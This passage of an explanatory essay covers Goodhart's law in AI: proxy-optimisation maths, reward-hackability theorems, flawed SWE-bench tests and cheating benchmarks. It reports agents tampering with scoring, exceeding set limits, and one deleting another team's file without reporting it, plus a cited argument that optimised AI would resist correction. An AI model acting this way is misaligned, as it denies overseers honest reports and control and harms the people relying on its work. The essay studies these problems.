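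The table gives the average true quality of the candidates selected under three kinds of error, when the true quality of all candidates is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first kind of error is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is exponential with a mean of 0.1, so large errors are more common. The third follows a power law. It is never below 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.1/x)³, so very large errors are more common still.

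| Candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

If the errors in the score are normally distributed, further optimisation still helps, because huge errors are so rare that a candidate with a very high score probably has high quality too.

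Once the selection threshold m is above 1, raising it further is useless if the errors are exponential. A candidate of quality g needs an error of at least m − g to be selected, which has probability e^(−10(m − g)). Raising m multiplies this probability by the same factor for good and bad candidates, so the mix of selected candidates stays the same.

With power-law errors, further optimisation does harm. Once m passes 1.1, the average quality is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m rises. Nearly all candidates with very high scores have them because of very large errors, and when the error is 10, the difference between a quality of 0.1 and 0.9 barely affects the score. Optimisation eventually loses all its gains, although in this example it never does worse than choosing at random.

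A developer could easily pick the wrong proxy here, because the power-law proxy has the highest correlation with quality across all candidates (0.96, against 0.94 for the other two) and also gives the best result at the top 10%. The same problem seems to arise with real reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on fixed tests but usually gave worse results once a chatbot was trained against them.

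El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least about the top half. The rule is very cautious. For the power-law proxy above, it sets the cutoff at the top 30%, but average quality keeps improving until about the top 8%. There is no such stopping point for normal errors.

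If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the highest scores go to the best candidates, even when quality and error both follow power laws.

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates. That is probably false for flattery, because a user with a terrible plan has the most to gain from candour and may be the most pleased by praise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which large errors are most common where the goal's value is lowest. The error has zero mean and the same variance for every value of the goal, yet the goal's expected value falls towards minus infinity as optimisation gets stronger.

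Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between goal and error more generally. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation keeps raising the goal whatever their correlation. They also give an example in which the goal cannot be negative, the error has a power-law tail and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal to zero, its worst value, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail. A thinner tail therefore does not guarantee safety under this kind of dependence. In one version of the example, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and in another with a thinner tail it cuts it to a sixteenth.

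### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that almost no proxy is safe regardless of how the optimiser behaves. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change in behaviour would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, and "unhackable" otherwise.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's scoring are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When the robot gains a proxy point, the owner loses at most the kitchen's point, so the owner is never worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot could raise its proxy score by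 cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, leaving the owner worse off.

Even the safer proxy fails if the robot's behaviour can be random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first has the higher proxy reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but it is worth only 0.6 to the owner, while the second is worth 1.5.

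The general theorem concerns a system that chooses among finitely many actions in finitely many situations, with a reward for each combination. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the available policies contain an open set, meaning that they include some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. If two reward functions are unhackable on these policies, and neither gives them all the same value, then both must rank the policies in the same order. Under these conditions, any proxy that ranks the policies differently from the goal is hackable.

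The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have weights that point in different directions, some small shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and the condition on policies allows that shift. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't rule this out, because such a shift is possible among them too.

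The theorem no longer applies when the list of policies is finite, and useful unhackable proxies do exist in that case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, showing that this existence result holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

The theorem does not show that every chatbot trained on a reward model will go wrong. It does not strictly cover chatbots, because a chatbot has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible conversations and so can't make every small change to its policy. Skalse and colleagues also stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts behaviour that training would never find, and it treats a harmless oddity (low proxy reward, high true reward) the same as a dangerous one. Laidlaw and co-authors proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions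 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the goal is hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the starting policy. Even the power-law proxy in the table is not hackable by that standard, though only barely.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the results on tails to argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation. They reason that training never quite achieves the objective developers write down, because data, computing power and models are finite, and that the written objective never fully captures what developers want. A gap between the goal and the trained system is therefore certain. Strong optimisation can make this gap harmful, and nobody can predict at what point, because that would require a formula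 for the goal. They conclude that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but a gap alone doesn't do harm. A proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount still gives the best answer the highest score. Optimisation also remains useful at any strength if the errors are normally distributed. The argument therefore depends on the claim that harmful gaps are the "plausible default". Maier and colleagues concede that the theorems cover only particular distributions and that nobody can know the tails for a real system. But not knowing how thick the tails are is no reason to favour thick tails over thin ones.

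Another argument for pessimism is that a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. This is plausible, and the answers full of apologies are consistent with it. The argument makes harm a serious possibility in many systems, but it doesn't show that harm is the normal outcome or that it begins at a level of optimisation developers will reach. In the example with 150 answers, the chatbot does better than its starting point until someone samples 24 million answers.

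The claim that no one can locate the turning point is also too strong. Gao and colleagues predicted the path of the gold score well beyond their data. A developer can also look for the turning point by checking a chatbot during training against fresh human judgements not used in the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with such judgements. The check is only as reliable as the judgements, and it finds the turning point after training has passed it. That delay was tolerable for GPT-4o, because OpenAI could restore the old version within a day or so.

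Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about cases where nobody could do that. They expect highly optimised systems that act on their own to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any objective. This claim doesn't follow from the theorems about tails and needs a separate argument. If it holds, waiting for signs of decline would be reckless, and stopping early would be worth a considerable loss of performance. For a chatbot that its developer can withdraw, the evidence supports the more modest rule of stopping optimisation when an independent measure of the goal stops improving. Their argument doesn't provide the number that a fixed limit would need.

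### Simpler metrics and narrower models

The economist Daron Acemoglu has proposed that developers change what they optimise rather than how hard they optimise it. In Social Europe in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, he argued that the problem is "distorted intelligence", not excessive intelligence. Companies train one large model on many imperfect metrics, such as user approval and the rate of completed tasks. Each round of training adjusts the whole model, so trying to raise one score may damage its behaviour elsewhere. Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work. He admits that he only suspects his diagnosis is right, since the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure.

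The GPT-4o episode partly supports him, because the update added a signal to an already complicated mixture and OpenAI struggled to foresee how the changes would combine. But the added signal was about as simple as a metric can be. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe reward hacking as a result of compressing many human aims into one score, and a simpler metric usually compresses them further. Dantzig's simple metric, dry weight, led to 500 gallons of vinegar. In the cleaning example, leaving out one room was safe, at least for a robot that didn't act at random, but leaving out two was not.

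Acemoglu's advice works better for metrics that are easy to check than for metrics that are merely short. Someone can compare a chatbot's answer to a sum with the correct one, and flattery won't change the result, but much of what people want from a chatbot has no correct answer to compare against.

Optimising a metric can also harm narrow models. The model in *Better Call Reward* did only legal reasoning, and its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

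This doesn't refute Acemoglu, who asked for metrics calibrated to each task and claimed only that training a narrow model to meet them shouldn't create broader problems. If the training makes a legal model worse, people get bad legal answers, but they don't have to worry about its effect on medical advice. Anyone relying on the model for legal work would still be worse off than before the training, and the answers would be more persuasive.

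## Coding agents judged by whether tests pass

Software seems easier to check than much of a chatbot's work because programmers write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. AI companies use tests to train and compare coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit code and run commands. But programmers write most tests to check one particular change to one project. Code can pass them without fixing the problem, or while fixing it in a way that nobody would want to keep.

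### From an issue to a set of tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the most popular one for coding agents. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. In each case, someone had reported a problem (an issue), and a developer had solved it with a proposed change (a pull request) that the project's maintainers accepted, or "merged". The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to that code.

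The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, which the agent does not see. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken anything that already worked. A patch has to pass every test in both sets, so a patch that fails one test out of fifty counts the same as no patch. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

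The goal is a fix that the maintainers could keep, and the tests are a proxy for it. They check what the code does with particular inputs, but not whether another programmer could read it, whether it duplicates a function the project already has, or whether the agent documented it and wrote its own tests. They usually don't check security either, unless the issue was about security.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's 2024 attempt to clean up the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three assigned to each, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks whose score became standard in announcements of new models.

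### How a bad patch passes and a good one fails

One of the 500 tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had switched off SymPy's automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2). The program crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The check for imaginary coordinates used a function that, with evaluation off, returned a value Python treats as true whatever the coordinates were.

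*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares two patches for this issue. The SymPy developers' patch changes the check so that it explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The table shows how each version treats a valid point and an invalid one, where i is the square root of −1.

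| Point | Evaluation | Original code | Developers' fix | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 2) | off | rejects (the reported bug) | accepts | accepts |
| (i, 1) | on | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (i, 1) | off | rejects | rejects | accepts (a new bug) |

CodeStory's patch stopped the user's crash but also removed the protection against invalid points. A single test for the last row would have exposed the error, but the benchmark had none, so the patch passed and the issue was counted as solved. Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions before they were sure the patch was wrong.

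Tests can also reject a good patch. In another task, the agent must change Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams show the types programmers declare for their variables. The developers' solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A patch that produced correct diagrams using a function with a different name would fail with an import error before the tests checked any diagrams.

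### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues re-examined patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, since an issue can allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. They estimate that weak tests had raised the agents' scores by 6.2 percentage points overall.

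Later studies tested patches more thoroughly and found more errors. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, added tests and repaired the program that reads the test results, which had misread some test names in more than half of the tasks. They identified 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. This 16.6-point drop suggests that the earlier estimate of 6.2 points was low, though some of the difference may come from the choice of agents. The new results are reliable only if the added tests don't reject valid alternatives, as the Pylint test did.

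### What reviewers thought of the patches

These studies all test whether the code works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also examined whether a project could use an agent's code. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. The issues had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%).

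METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as written. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one did not work properly. The staff estimated that a passing patch would take another 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

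In one case the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. Its code worked, but it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use an existing function that did part of the job. METR guessed that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes.

Four passing patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much software needs. METR used a basic agent and did little to improve its instructions.

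METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which patches were human-written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

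Because of that result, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If 60 of a model's 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 24, its benchmark score is 60% and its adjusted acceptance rate is 24%/0.68, or about 35%. Across the five models, the gap between the two averaged 24.2 percentage points, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue.

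The gap depends partly on how METR set up the comparison. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after receiving comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the one-half figure may no longer hold. METR found some sign that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, but the trend was much smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

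### Why OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year before. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% the tests required details that the issue did not specify, as with Pylint. In 18.8% the tests checked for extra functionality. One SymPy task, for example, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

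Those percentages come to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark even if the other 362 tasks were all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for measurable improvement.

METR and OpenAI measured unfair rejections differently. METR counted valid patches that failed the tests. Its maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid patch, and it examined only tasks that a strong model often failed. If unfair rejections are more common than METR assumed, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points.

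OpenAI's second reason was contamination, which means that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training. The projects are public, and companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option named `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the option from the project's release history. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

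That recommendation did not last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated review judged 27.4% of them broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Meanwhile, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests are a likely reason, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

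OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because pull requests come out of long conversations between people and rarely make clean, self-contained exercises. Other evaluators have moved to longer projects. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports 1,300 attempts at 20 very long tasks. No system it tested in June solved more than 30% of the tasks on a single try, though newer models have come out since. A language model helped to audit every attempt for cheating, a check that was not routine in many earlier coding benchmarks.

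### When passing is the target

A careless agent will sometimes pass weak tests by luck. Training on tests adds optimisation pressure by rewarding whatever makes them pass. *ImpossibleBench* is a set of programming problems in which passing the tests conflicts with honest work. According to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), one visible test in each problem expects a wrong value, so every correct solution fails. Agents in that study had instructions not to tamper with the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore earn the label "accepted" only by cheating, while honest agents failed or gave up.

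On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes one for cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

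OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with published weights in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide enough (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) to make the order of the models that cheated least uncertain, but too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

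Even the lowest rate might be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's report as saying that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 50 of them daily would cheat about twice in a five-day week.

These rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the results of Gray Swan's benchmark for a model called Beam. In 6 of 44 runs, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. In a security exercise that it could complete within the permitted limits, it stayed within them in all five runs. When it could succeed only by exceeding the limits, it exceeded them in four of five runs. A benchmark with more exercises of the second kind would have given the same model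 a higher overall rate.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating in ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and board games. Gray Swan's scenarios state what the agent must not do. Phan and colleagues mostly rely on common sense, arguing that an interviewer can expect independent work without listing every forbidden trick. In the software tasks, an agent counted as cheating if it searched for the existing solution. Three models appear in both the Gray Swan and *CheatBench* published results.

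| Model | Gray Swan, all scenarios | Phan and colleagues, all tasks | Phan and colleagues, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

Both tests put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of the other two models, but they rank those two in opposite orders. On software tasks, the nine agents' cheating rates ranged from 0% to 68%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in only 5% of software tasks but in most tasks overall, so an agent's overall cheating rate is a poor guide to how often it will cheat when programming.

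Telling the agents not to cheat often but not always reduced cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

### Four remedies and their faults

Hidden tests stop an agent from writing code that just returns the expected answers. But SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the start, and that did not help with the missing row in the SymPy example. Tests also don't stay secret once the solutions are public. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents on SWE-bench Verified using information that a programmer in the simulated situation would not have had. Hidden tests may also add little to the detection of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities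 to cheat and found that adding hidden tests barely improved detection.

Having people review a sample of patches takes less work than one might expect. Suppose an agent passes 6,000 of 10,000 tasks, and maintainers accept 110 of 200 passing patches chosen at random. The estimated share of tasks with an acceptable patch is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%, with a margin of error of about four points. That is precise enough for a buyer to see that the 60% pass rate is misleading. But a sample this size is a poor way to find rare cheating. If 0.8% of passing patches involved cheating, there would be a 20% chance that the sample contained none of them, and a reviewer might not recognise one that it did contain. Reviewers also disagree with one another, as METR's 68% figure shows.

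Language models can read every attempt, and Gabor and colleagues found a model judge highly effective in clear cases. But such judges tend to over-credit, meaning that they pass a failed attempt because the agent described it fluently and confidently. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce this by improving the rubric, the written criteria the judge applies. The method repeatedly rewrites the rubric so that the judge's verdicts agree better with known outcomes, then freezes it for use on new attempts.

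On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts with the new rubric, down from 17.3%. That is a reduction of a third, though the paper calls it roughly half, and it amounts to a difference of three attempts. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved programming, so the result is at most encouraging for code review.

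Quinn and colleagues defend the focus on false passes by arguing that a false pass means shipping a broken agent, while a false fail only means trying again. That is usually right for a company about to release a product, but less obviously right for a benchmark, where a judge that fails too much good work can rank the wrong system first. If developers train an agent on the judge's verdicts, the judge becomes a reward model, with the usual risks of over-optimisation.

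New tasks remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, but only until the new tasks become public too. SWE-bench Pro shows that this benefit may not last long, and that a replacement can have much the same faults as the original. Keeping the tasks private would make them useful for longer, but outsiders could no longer check them for mistakes like the Pylint one. Writing tasks by hand is slow, and a small benchmark is sensitive to errors. With only 20 tasks, one faulty test can change a score by five percentage points.

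### The case for automatic tests

Once someone has written tests, a developer can run them on every new model without asking maintainers to read another 296 patches, and the same patch will normally get the same result. Tests are also good at catching code that doesn't work, which is what they were designed to do. In METR's first study, all 11 of the reviewed patches that failed the tests lacked working core functions, compared with one of the four that passed. A programmer who knows that a patch fails a fair test therefore doesn't need to read it any further.

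Scores that are too high for every system may still rank the systems correctly, and METR says it is not advising against using benchmarks to compare models. The evidence on rankings is mixed. When Yu, Zhu and colleagues corrected SWE-bench Verified, about three-quarters of the entries kept their rank and the top two tied for first. The leader fell to fifth under the tougher tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues.

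As another check, METR used its maintainers' decisions to estimate the length of task each model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Task length judged by tests | Task length judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
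| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code was of much lower quality than the Anthropic models'. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, and that a difference of two minutes between models means little. Even so, tests are most likely to misrank two systems when one writes tidier code, because they don't measure tidiness. They are more reliable for comparing successive versions of the same agent, or systems whose scores are far apart. A company choosing between two leading agents a few points apart would learn more by having its own programmers review some patches from each.

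## How the scoring rule changes the verdict on the same model

When METR replaced automatic tests with maintainers' decisions, GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last among five models. A ranking can also change when everyone agrees which answers are right, because it depends on the formula that turns those answers into a score. That formula is an objective function, like cost in Stigler's diet problem, and the benchmark's designers choose it.

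### Counting the same answers in different ways

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on every try. Model B answers the same 80% of questions correctly on every try and always gets the rest wrong.

| What counts as success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in five tries at a question | 99.999% | 80% |
| A right answer on a single try | 90% | 80% |
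| Five right answers in five tries at the same question | 59% | 80% |
| Right answers to five different questions, one try each | 59% | 33% |

One right answer in five tries is enough when wrong answers do little harm and are easy to recognise, for instance when a program can check each one. The single-try score suits someone who asks once and acts on the reply. Requiring all five answers to be right suits an organisation that wants to leave some questions to the model without supervision. It can do this with B by finding the questions B gets wrong and giving them to staff, but not with A, which might get any question wrong.

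A does better than B at a job with five different steps that must all succeed, even though the rule is again "all five right". A's mistakes are also easier to remove. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer makes A right 99.1% of the time but leaves B at 80%. An organisation that can run each question five times may therefore prefer A, despite its worse consistency score.

Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, which is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all questions. Pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed, which is the average of pᵢᵏ. Both equal the single-try score when k is 1. For a given single-try score, a model that is equally likely to succeed on every question has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k.

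Real models differ in this way too. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes in land seen in satellite images, reports how often each model was right in three attempts at 226 questions. Its counts give these scores:

| Model | Right at least once | Average single attempt | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 78% | 73% |

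On a single attempt, DeepSeek Flash is about level with GPT-6 Astra and ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra. When all three attempts must be right, it is behind both. The reversal with Terra depends on 12 questions, so it might not hold on a different set. A single run can also hide a wide difference in consistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped after one run, but Astra solved all 25 problems in one group on all three runs, while Sol did so for only 16 of them.

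### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark that tests models on repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A model answers each prompt four times and earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

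The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% under the 16-answer rule. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while the weakest of the 18 got 18.6% of families right.

If Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the time. Its much higher score shows that the mistakes cluster in certain families of tasks, which makes it more like B than A. A company may be able to keep those tasks away from the model. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images.

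Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on one try can still fail most tasks with many steps. If errors are independent, a model with 96% accuracy will fail most tasks of 17 or more steps. But this follows from the single-try score alone. The 16-answer rule adds information about repeated requests for nearly the same thing, while a long job of unrelated steps is more like the last row of the table for A and B.

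How Kelly and colleagues selected the questions also affects what the scores mean. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to fail each original question, and reviewers had to find a failure absurd, a criterion the paper calls "Shock Value". The exam therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails at ordinary requests, which would require a sample of them. Mistakes that look foolish, such as a miscounted mug, also differ from costly ones, such as a wrong figure in a tax return, which can look perfectly sensible.

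The original questions also had to be easy for people: at least three of four human raters answered each one correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This selection favoured people over the models, yet the best models still scored higher than the raters on one attempt. The raters' 90.8% can't be compared with 85.8%, because a person asked 16 times would also make occasional mistakes.

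### ARC-AGI-3 with two set-ups

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, so remembering earlier moves matters a great deal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted set-up uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model, which keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's results for two later models.

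| Model | Standard set-up | Cost | Adapted set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,100 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100% | $4,100 |

The three models differ by up to 15 points under the standard set-up but by at most two under the adapted one. The adapted set-up is therefore a poor way to rank the models, though it shows a lot about what each can do with its usual memory.

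OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The company argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software along with the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without any provider's special settings made the comparison fair. But a common interface can suit some models better than others. One point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older connection to OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's already had.

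Both scores are legitimate. A customer who will use OpenAI's memory features should care more about the 100%, and a researcher who wants every model to work under the same conditions should care more about the 70.3%. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced without a label that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and anyone who compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the set-up.

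The human standard also involved choices. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among only those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted set-up, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. Costs are even harder to compare, because ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, but a game costs less than a tenth of a cent if it counts only the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy.

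### Freelance work and the all-or-nothing bar

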